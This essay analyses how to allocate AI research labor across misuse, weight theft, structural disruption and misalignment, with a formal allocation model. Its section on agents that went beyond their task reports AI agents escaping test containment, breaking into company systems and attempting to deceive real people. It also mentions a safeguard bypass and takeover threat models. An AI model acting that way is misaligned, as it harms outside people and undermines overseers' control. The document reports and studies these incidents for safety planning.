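# Matching AI Research Labor to the Risk Expected to Bind First

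## AI research labor and the choice of what to spend it on

The companies that build the most advanced AI now use AI systems for much of their own research. The same systems could do other work, such as looking for flaws in power grid software or studying how to keep later AI systems under human control. A company that owns such systems, or a foundation with the money to rent them, may be able to direct an enormous amount of this labor for perhaps a year before AI becomes too dangerous to use this way. Someone has to decide which problems the systems will work on during that time.

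By default, most AI research labor will go into making better AI, because that is where the commercial pressure lies. Several strategists want to move much of it to protective work instead, but different dangers call for different protections. Patching software does little against a new biological virus, and neither patches nor vaccines help much if two governments go to war over who controls AI. The sensible way to divide the labor therefore depends on which danger seems likely to arrive first and how long each kind of protection takes to build.

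### What the labor consists of

AI research labor is research and engineering work that AI systems do. A company runs many copies of a model as agents, giving each copy a task and tools such as a code editor and computers for experiments. The copies write code, run experiments, read the results and choose what to try next, without a person directing each step. Much of ordinary research is a long chain of such choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

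Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Soni (2026), in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, writes that Claude led only 1% of the work in March, and that by August it collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

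The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number deserves some caution, but an outside assessment points in the same direction. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found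 most informative. AI is therefore very probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

### What limits it

AI agents and their experiments both need computing power, which Wheatley reports is among the easiest inputs to verify. That makes it a natural unit for a portfolio, and how a company uses it is good evidence of the company's priorities. According to Soni, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true safety shares may be somewhat higher.

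When research labor gets faster, progress speeds up by a smaller factor. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses that labor working about five times faster would only double the overall pace of AI progress. Protective work that waits on experiments should see a similarly limited speedup, and work that waits on factories or clinical trials will speed up even less.

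Anyone outside the companies also has the problem of getting access to the best models. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2024 led technical AI safety grants at the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), discussed this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast. More than 80% of the funder's grant money went to paying people, and Cotra thought that in a few years most of it might be better spent on renting AI. But a developer with a clear lead may keep its best model to itself, or charge an enormous price because it would rather use the chips to train the next model. A funder can hedge against the price by owning chips or shares in chipmakers, but it would still need a deal with a developer to run the latest model on its own chips.

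Somebody then has to check the results. If people check everything, the research can go only as fast as they can check it, but if they check very little, they are trusting systems whose aims they cannot yet verify. Cotra regards finding a level of checking between these extremes as a crucial step for any plan that relies on AI labor.

### The window

*AI for AI safety* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explains why timing matters so much. It considers a developer whose best AI grows steadily more capable. At any moment, the developer knows how to safely handle AI only up to a certain level of capability, which Carlsmith calls the safety range. If the AI's capability exceeds that range, the developer may lose control of it.

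Two feedback loops determine whether that happens. In the capabilities loop, people use capable AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the same work. In the safety loop, people use AI that is still safe to improve their methods for making AI safe, their judgement of how risky a given system is, and their ability to hold back when the risk is too high. These improvements make it safe to use more capable AI, which can then do more of the protective work. Carlsmith hopes that the safety loop will either outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. He concedes in a footnote that restraint has a drawback even in this simple picture, because a developer that holds its AI at one level also stops getting better labor for protective work.

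The best time to run the safety loop intensively is when AI is in what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", the range of capability in which it can radically improve safety work but, given the precautions around it, cannot disempower humanity. The window is the time that AI spends in this range.

The window's length depends on the width of that range and the speed of progress. If the range covers two years of progress at the old pace, AI crosses it in one year at twice that pace and in about ten weeks at ten times that pace. Slowing down lengthens the window, and so do better precautions, because they raise the level at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. Carlsmith thinks a limited supply of restraint may do the most good inside the sweet spot, where the extra time goes to heavily AI-assisted work. But he adds that the supply may not be limited, since early practice could make later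 restraint easier, and that people have good reason to distrust a company that promises to slow down at the last second.

One reader commented under the essay that capability is not really a single quantity, and that every developer has its own safety range. Carlsmith accepts the simplification because it gives people a picture they can use. The reader's point matters somewhat for dividing up labor, because a model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at designing treaties. It would then be useful for software work well before it was useful for diplomacy. Carlsmith allows for this, and suggests that AI might become useful for coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires.

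Cotra calls much the same period "crunch time" and ties it to the automation of AI research at the leading companies. After that, progress that people had expected to take ten years or more might take a year or two, or even six months. On Cotra's default path, the world might have about 12 months before superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could easily take over. Cotra proposes using those months to redirect as much AI labor as possible from building better AI to protecting against it.

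The share of AI labor that goes into further AI progress can range from almost all to none, so a pause is a matter of degree. Moving labor away from AI progress is one form of pacing, the deliberate slowing of automated AI research. Cotra would much rather stretch the transition over ten years or longer and use the time for protective work. That work should also start before crunch time. Crunch time matters because the limited time favors tasks that finish quickly, and because AI that is good at AI research can help fill in its own missing skills, for example in biodefence.

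### Whether anyone would notice in time

Cotra says the plan works only if people notice the window as they approach it, and if the window lasts at least six months or a year even when nobody slows down much. If AI instead passes some threshold and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, the plan fails, and probably nobody would notice until it was too late.

The plan could also fail if AI capabilities arrive in the wrong order. AI might become brilliant at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, so the months would pass without any labor useful for protection. Or a specialised model might be able to design viruses before any model has the knowledge of medicine and society needed to work out countermeasures. Carlsmith adds the possibility that any AI able to help radically would also be able to take over. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence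 Research Institute, a long-standing and very pessimistic AI safety group, hold the related view that people, probably with enhanced minds, must make radical progress on alignment before AI labor can safely help.

So far the change has been gradual enough for insiders, at least, to see it happening. Claude's share of research leadership at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in about five months, which is very fast but not a matter of days. The change is harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration shows up when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Specialists also underestimated it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15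 to 1.3 times this year.

Warnings also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgement on November 5, nearly four months later. A delay that long would use up more than half of a six-month window. Cotra, by then at METR, went further, writing in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic seemed to have already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

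Developers are looking for better measures of model capabilities. Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released OpenAI's record and proposed common limits that each developer would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become much better at research while its loss stayed the same. Cotra would rather see how many code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed, and whether a company is finding new insights faster than before, which is a clear signal but a late one.

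We can't tell from these measures how long the window will last. According to Lorica's summary, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that near full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If that is roughly right, planning for a year of useful labor is reasonable but not cautious.

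### Four risks and the work that answers each

Carlsmith's essay is about one danger, AI that escapes human control. Cotra's list is broader, and a company or funder choosing a portfolio has at least four risks to consider.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause serious harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Weight theft means an outsider or an insider copying a model's weights without permission. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Structural disruption is harm from AI's effects on power, institutions, the economy or relations between states, rather than from one malicious user or misaligned system. A war between the United States and China over AI would be an example. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend,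 which at worst could include taking power for itself.

| Risk | Protective work | One task for AI research labor |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyber hardening and biodefence | Find and patch flaws in power-grid software before attackers find them |
| Weight theft | Security of AI developers | Search a developer's network for routes by which an intruder could copy the weights |
| Structural disruption | Governance capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to understand AI, make decisions and agreements about it, and enforce them | Design a way for two rival states to check that each is keeping an agreement on AI |
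| Misalignment | Alignment research, which studies how to give AI the intended aims and keep it under oversight | Run experiments on whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching |

AI will not be equally good at all of these tasks, and some protections take so long to build that people must start before the window opens. The rows also overlap somewhat. A thief who copies a model's weights may then misuse the model. Better software security protects both the power grid and the weights. Carlsmith also counts it as a defence against misaligned AI, because it makes it harder for such a system to copy itself out of its developer's computers or break into other people's. Stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic, by contrast, does not make a developer's servers more secure.

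## What it means for a risk to bind first

A risk binds first if, without further protective work, it would close the window before any other risk did. To apply this definition, a planner assumes that nobody starts new protective projects while AI progress continues as expected, then considers when each of the four risks alone would close the window. Nobody knows these dates, so in practice the planner estimates the probability that each risk would come first.

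The window can end in two ways. The first is that AI becomes catastrophically dangerous or has already caused the catastrophe. The second is that the AI people can get is no longer good enough for protective research, for instance because a government has banned the best models or a war has destroyed the data centers. The sweet spot in *AI for AI safety* ends only in the first way, but a planner who has lost AI labor to a ban can't do the work either. A short interruption uses up part of the window without ending it, unless the labor comes back too late to finish anything.

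### Four rankings that people confuse with it

The risk that does harm first isn't necessarily the one that binds first. Criminals have been using AI to break into companies for months, and researchers have kept using it. If a war over chip factories were the first thing to stop researchers from using AI, structural disruption would have bound first, even though misuse had done harm long before.

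The most probable risk need not bind first either. Suppose that, with no further protective work, misuse has a 60% chance of closing the window within two years and no chance after that. Misalignment can't close it before the third year, but has a 90% chance of closing it if nothing else does. Misuse then binds first in 60% of cases and misalignment in only 36%, which is 90% of the 40% of cases where misuse doesn't close the window.

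A forum post, *Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk*, argues on similar grounds against putting alignment first. It treats a 15% risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment as conditional on the world first surviving other harms from AI, and puts the unconditional risk well below 5%. People might not survive the earlier harms, or might make AI safer while dealing with them, or the harms might slow AI research so much that the later danger never arrives. Those estimates require these possibilities to remove more than two thirds of the later danger in total, which is a lot to assume. The reasoning about order holds even if the true reduction is much smaller.

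Expert surveys usually measure the probability and severity of risks, so they don't settle which risk will bind first. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That estimate would be the same whether most of the danger fell in the first year or the last. The experts expected the most severe harms from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralized power and false information, but a planner can't infer from severity when those harms would occur.

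The worst outcome may well come after less severe ones. A misaligned AI that took permanent control of the world would be far worse than a cyberattack that cut the power to most data centers for a year. But the cyberattack might happen first, and it would stop the research that could have prevented the takeover. How much extra weight to give a permanent loss is a separate question.

Finally, AI labor may do little about the risk that binds first. If two governments were months away from a war over AI, a foundation with thousands of AI agents could have them patch the software of every hospital in both countries without changing the chance of war. Structural disruption would bind first in this case, but the extra labor would do more good against misuse. A planner needs to know both which risk binds first and where labor helps most, and has to update the order of risks as work gets done. If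 better security delays catastrophic misuse by two years, another risk may then bind first.

### Where weight theft fits

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts risks into four areas by what drives them, because different drivers call for different protections. In misuse, the user is the adversary and tells the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, nobody is the adversary. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or controls would not have prevented the harm.

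The DeepMind researchers focus on misuse and misalignment. They think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply.

Shah and colleagues treat the security of model weights as a protection against misuse rather than as a separate area, because someone who steals the weights is another bad actor seeking dangerous capabilities. They also describe a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out, which combines misuse with misalignment. They say that their four areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

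Treating theft as a separate risk from misuse helps in dividing up labor, because securing one developer's network is a different job from securing the world's hospitals. But stolen weights cause no harm until somebody uses them, so if a gang steals a model and uses it to shut down banks across a continent, it's unclear whether theft or misuse was the risk that bound.

The best test is to ask which protection would have kept the window open. If the gang could have done the same damage with a model that anyone can download, better security at the developer would not have helped, and misuse binds. If the gang needed the stolen model, theft binds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well at cyberattacks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025,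 the gap was six to ten months.

Stealing the best released model gives a thief a lead of perhaps half a year over someone who waits for a free equivalent, and stealing an unreleased model may give a longer one. In a one-year window, that lead is easily long enough for theft to bind.

Theft can also close the window by starting a race. A rival state that copies the leading model may catch up overnight, and the original developer may then drop precautions it had time for while ahead. If the developer would otherwise have kept them, theft binds, even if a misaligned system directly causes the disaster.

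Sometimes either protection would have prevented the disaster. Secure servers would have stopped the thief, and well-patched banks would have survived the attack. Whether the disaster is labeled theft or misuse then hardly matters, but the planner should count its probability only once.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On November 3, 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. At that point, software companies were finding many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running agent software designed for security testing, using either cheap open models or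 access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

This is good evidence that misuse is already doing harm and that attackers don't need the newest models to do it, but much weaker evidence that misuse will bind first. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers no capability they would normally lack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. More attacks on poorly defended systems are little evidence of whether attackers can breach well-defended ones.

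The attackers' goals matter too. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want. Most criminals want money, which they couldn't get from a society in ruins. Catastrophic misuse therefore probably requires either an attacker with unusual aims or an attack that spreads much further than intended.

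The trend spans only about three months and does not cover biological weapons. The current tools are also easy to detect, so the agency may be missing quieter attacks.

Some NCSC forecasts support putting misuse early. David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement of November 2026. If the window lasts about 12 months, as Cotra suggests, such attacks could come before or after it closes.

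### AI agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for ways to pass a very difficult test, and nobody had told them to attack either company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but security staff did not uncover the intrusion until July 19.

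AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident at AISI later that month. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempts, which included deceiving real people, failed partly because a person reviewing the agent's work was suspicious. AISI found no resulting harm.

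Anthropic also found four incidents of its own, in tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

Misalignment is the better description of these cases, though that isn't obvious. People had given the agents a hacking task, and the agents attacked the wrong targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. If it really believed that, the DeepMind scheme would count its attacks as mistakes. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other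 companies gave similar results. Still, cases like these give some support to Ngo (2024), who proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*.

The incidents show that misalignment can directly interrupt AI research labor, because they involved systems that do this work or resemble those that do. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and put more computing power into monitoring. These measures could shorten or extend the window. Quarantining a model removes some useful labor, but delaying the training of its successors is a form of pacing that gives people more time to use the models they still have.

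These incidents aren't enough to conclude that misalignment will bind first. The agents were trying to pass tests, and the incidents don't show that they could have held on to power against people determined to stop them. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, can't be applied to ordinary research because the agents had open internet access, no filters against cyber misuse, and a hard task that sometimes appeared to have no permitted solution.

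### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

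The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

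If the order had been permanent and had covered every leading model, it would have ended the window, and structural disruption would have bound first, not misuse. Fear of misuse triggered the order, but nobody is known to have harmed anyone with this technique, so stopping attackers would not have prevented it. An agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is might have prevented it. If a real attack had led the government to impose the ban, misuse would have bound first, because preventing the attack would also have prevented the ban.

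This reading relies heavily on the account of Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. Others disagree about the government's motives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to security fears and argues that the administration had set up an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary. The page also includes the suspicion that officials were never very worried about the model and were pursuing a feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. If the feud was the real cause, better protection against misuse would not have helped.

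The settlement included better safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which hinders some protective work.

Of these events, only the withdrawal took leading models away from nearly all their users, and it came with almost no warning. Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern. A political decision can thus stop AI research labor much faster than most protective projects can finish.

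The government's legal reasoning could apply far beyond Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the government treated remote use of a model as an export, although three of its earlier opinions had treated remote use of cloud software differently. A foundation that rents AI labor and employs foreign researchers would be directly exposed to such controls.

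Still, the episode shows only that politics can interrupt the labor. The models were unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a one-year window, while Anthropic's other models stayed available. Defenders also regained access before the public did, and they may have alternatives. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own systems to respond to its July breach.

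An interruption could last longer. IFP, an American think tank, worries that a backlash against disruption from AI could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers, which would be harder to reverse quickly than one licensing order.

### Signals that should change a planner's expectation

None of these events closed the window, so a planner in December 2026 should treat any ordering of the risks as provisional and decide in advance what would change it.

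The NCSC's finding that good practice prevents nearly all attacks is a useful baseline for cyber misuse. The case that misuse will bind first would be much stronger if attackers began getting into well-defended organisations, or if an AI-assisted attack cut off power or water for weeks. An increase in small attacks should matter less, and so should a rise in the number of known software flaws, since defenders are finding them too.

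The gap between open and closed models affects how soon misuse and theft are each expected to bind. If the gap keeps shrinking, more attackers will have strong tools without stealing anything, which makes misuse more likely to bind first. If it widens, stealing a closed model becomes more worthwhile. IFP expects that automated research could widen the gap between what a leading company uses internally and what the public can get, which would also make theft more tempting. If a state is confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights, theft should move up the order of risks at once.

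With misalignment, the conditions of an incident matter more than the number of incidents. An agent that attacked outsiders during ordinary research, with the normal safeguards on, would be a much worse sign than another hacking test gone wrong. A trend across model generations also matters, and there is already some evidence of one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated tests in which OpenAI's newer model made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers had turned its cyber filters off, so this result should only somewhat raise the expectation that misalignment will bind first. A lower attack rate in its successors should reduce that expectation again.

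Structural disruption should move up if a government withdraws several developers' models at once, keeps them unavailable for months or refuses to exempt defenders. Government pressure already seems to extend beyond one company. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Two developments would point the other way. An Anthropic customer has asked a court to strike down the June order as beyond the government's powers, and a ruling for the customer would make sudden withdrawals less likely. The government could also publish its rules. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a framework for leading models in early August but declined to make it public. If developers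 could read it, they would have some idea of what might get a model withdrawn.

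## How the expected first risk changes the best division of labor

Giving the most labor to whichever risk will probably bind first is often a mistake. An early date strongly affects what a planner should do first, but it may not affect how much labor each risk should get in total.

### A model with two risks

The model below is an illustration built for this reference, and its numbers are round ones chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. Each risk has a date on which it either closes the window or passes. If nobody does any protective work, the risk closes the window with probability R. After x units of labor, that probability falls to

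r = R × exp(−kx)

where k is the effectiveness of the labor. If k is 0.1, each unit removes about a tenth of the risk that remains, so about seven units halve it, and later units remove less than earlier ones. Labor counts only if the planner spends it before the risk's date. For the later of two risks, R is the probability that it closes the window if the earlier one hasn't. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives safety knowledge the same exponential effect in a much fuller model of how an AI developer should divide its computing power.

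The planner wants to get past both risks. The probability of doing so is

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

One more unit of labor on risk 1 lowers r₁ by about k₁r₁, which raises S by k₁r₁(1 − r₂). Dividing by S gives the proportional gain, k₁r₁/(1 − r₁). The same steps for risk 2 give k₂r₂/(1 − r₂). The next unit therefore does the most good on the risk with the highest value of

k × r/(1 − r)

The fraction r/(1 − r) is the odds that the risk closes the window, so the planner compares each risk's remaining odds multiplied by the effectiveness of labor on it. Putting labor into one risk lowers its odds until the other becomes the better use. The two products are equal at the best division, unless a date prevents it or one risk never warrants any labor. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (Rao, 2026) proves the general result that when a person divides practice time among skills,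 with diminishing returns and results that add up, the last hour should be worth the same on every skill that gets any practice. The result applies here because the logarithm of S is a sum with one term for each risk.

The date of a risk matters only because it limits how much labor can be applied to that risk in time. The date itself is not in the formula.

### The worked example

Suppose misuse arrives at month 6 with R = 0.10, and misalignment at month 18 with R = 0.20. Labor is equally effective against both, with k = 0.1, and the planner has one unit a month, or 18 in all. Because k is the same for both, the best division leaves the two risks equal:

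0.10 × exp(−0.1x) = 0.20 × exp(−0.1(18 − x))

The solution is x = (18 − 10 ln 2)/2, or about 5.5. Misuse gets 5.5 units, misalignment gets 12.5, and each then has a probability of about 5.7%.

All 5.5 units of labor for misuse are needed in the first six months, so misuse takes nearly all of the early labor. If both risks fell at month 18, the equation would give the same totals, so moving misuse a year earlier changes only the order of the work.

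If misuse arrives at month 3 instead, only three units can go to it in time. All three should go to misuse and the other 15 to misalignment, so the earlier date cuts the total for misuse from 5.5 units to 3. With R and k fixed, an earlier date sometimes reduces the total a risk should get but never increases it.

Getting the order wrong is expensive, as these plans for the original example show:

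| Plan for the 18 units | Units that reach misuse in time | Units on misalignment | Chance that either risk closes the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protective work | 0 | 0 | 28.0% |
| 31% of labor on misuse every month | 1.8 | 12.5 | 13.6% |
| Misalignment only | 0 | 18 | 13.0% |
| Misuse for 5.5 months, then misalignment | 5.5 | 12.5 | 11.2% |

The plan that assigns 31% of labor to misuse every month does worse than ignoring misuse, even though its totals are exactly right, because two thirds of its misuse work comes after the date.

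A planner can also go wrong by applying the rule one month at a time. At the start, a unit of misalignment work raises S by 2.5% and a unit of misuse work raises it by 1.1%. Misalignment work keeps the larger effect until it has received about seven units. A planner who chose the more effective work each month would therefore reach the misuse date with no misuse work done.

The planner has to work out the totals for the whole period first, then start with the earliest date. *A Survey of Algorithms for Separable Convex Optimization with Linear Ascending Constraints* (2016) describes a method for doing this with many uses at once. On paper, it assigns each unit to the use where it helps most, among those that can take another unit without breaking any limit. The planner can then take the units for misalignment from the later months, which leaves the early ones for misuse.

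Effectiveness can matter much more than dates. Suppose AI is only a fifth as effective against misuse, so that k for misuse is 0.02. The first unit of misuse work would then raise S by 0.22%, while one more unit of misalignment work would raise it by 0.34%, even after all 18 units have gone to misalignment. Misuse should therefore get no labor, even though it comes first and has a 10% chance of closing the window. The planner should give misuse some labor if its k is above about 0.03, or if its R is about 0.15 instead of 0.10.

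### Uncertain dates and a growing supply of labor

Planners don't know when each risk will arrive. Suppose misuse is equally likely to arrive at month 3 or month 9, so the average is still month 6. The first three units of misuse work count either way. After that, if the planner can't tell whether the danger has passed, more misuse work has only an even chance of counting, which halves its expected value. Misalignment work then becomes the better use of labor, so misuse gets 3 units instead of 5.5.

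If the planner can tell at month 3 that the danger is still ahead, the best total goes back up to 5.5. Good warning signs are therefore worth having even if they don't help with the protective work.

The supply of labor probably won't stay constant either. According to Gan, Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If the supply of labor grows at that rate, the planner gets 2.6 of the same 18 units in the first six months, 5.1 in the second, and 10.3 in the third. All 2.6 early units should go to misuse, because work on misalignment can wait for the much larger supply that comes later.

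The same reasoning applies to labor that other people will supply. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asks how to divide safety work between an early case, in which AI comes within 20 years of the paper, and a late case, in which it comes in the five decades after that. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work on it, so the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total the problem will eventually receive. The comparison multiplies three ratios: how likely the early case is relative to the late one, how well people today can tell what each case will need, and how much more total work the late case will get.

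Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed at the ratios, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These make work on the early case about three times as valuable, even though that case is much less likely. The 20-year cut-off is out of date, but the reasoning still applies to a funder choosing among risks. If the large companies will put huge amounts of labor into alignment in the second year, a funder with labor available now can do more good by directing it at risks that come before then.

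Cotton-Barratt also gives a second model that supports the opposite conclusion. If work on a problem attracts more people to it, early effort on the late case keeps growing, and under the median guesses that work is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. In an earlier article, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly favors near-term work that builds a field and sets its direction. That kind of growth mattered a great deal when trained people were scarce. It matters less when a planner can rent thousands of agents at once, though people still have to check what the agents produce.

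### Linked risks and projects with a minimum size

The formula for S assumes that the risks are independent and that each project reduces only one of them. But some work, such as software security, reduces several. Suppose a unit of security work has a k of 0.1 against misuse and 0.03 against misalignment. The planner adds the two gains, so at the best division in the worked example, that unit is worth 30% more than a unit of pure alignment research.

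*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model of disaster spending for Iowa. The most effective projects, especially those that reduced several hazards, were often among the best choices at different budgets. When the researchers assumed projects were less effective, the best plans included more cheap projects that covered several hazards.

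Risks can also share a cause. Careless companies and weak governments, for example, may make both misuse and misalignment more likely. In the extreme case, misalignment would close the window in every world where misuse would. The total danger then equals the larger of the two probabilities, and reducing the smaller one does not lower it.

This reverses the earlier answer about effectiveness. With k = 0.02 for misuse, the planner should now spend all six early months on it, because later work can bring misalignment well below 10%, after which misuse is the larger danger, however slowly labor reduces it. Real risks probably lie somewhere between full independence and complete overlap, so low effectiveness alone isn't quite enough reason to abandon a risk.

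A second risk can also raise or lower the value of working on the first, and which it does depends largely on what would be lost and whether people could recover from it. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) considers two disasters that would each halve society's consumption. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert one disaster if it were the only danger, but 40% if the other were coming too, because people who are already poorer suffer more from a further loss. In the survival model, by contrast, a larger misalignment risk makes misuse work less valuable, because the world it saves may not last.

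If a project is useless below a minimum size, the planner should either finish it or not start it. Suppose misuse work does nothing unless all six early units go to it. A planner who looks only at the next unit will never start, because the first unit alone has no value. Yet completing the project lowers the total risk to 11.2%, compared with 13.0% for working on misalignment alone. Spending only three units on misuse is worse than either, at 14.0%. If the project needs eight units before month 6, it can't be finished in time, so misuse should get nothing.

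When several projects are all-or-nothing, the planner has to compare whole combinations. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes. If society can avert only one, the first is clearly the best choice. But the best plan overall is to avert the second and third and accept the first. A planner who dealt with the most important danger before considering the others would miss this plan.

### When the need for safety work peaks

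So far, we have assumed that misalignment becomes a risk on a single date, which is too simple. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt treats the safety work that a dangerous technology needs as a tax on the work that makes it more capable. A 10% safety tax means spending 10 cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability. The rate needed to stay safe changes as the technology advances.

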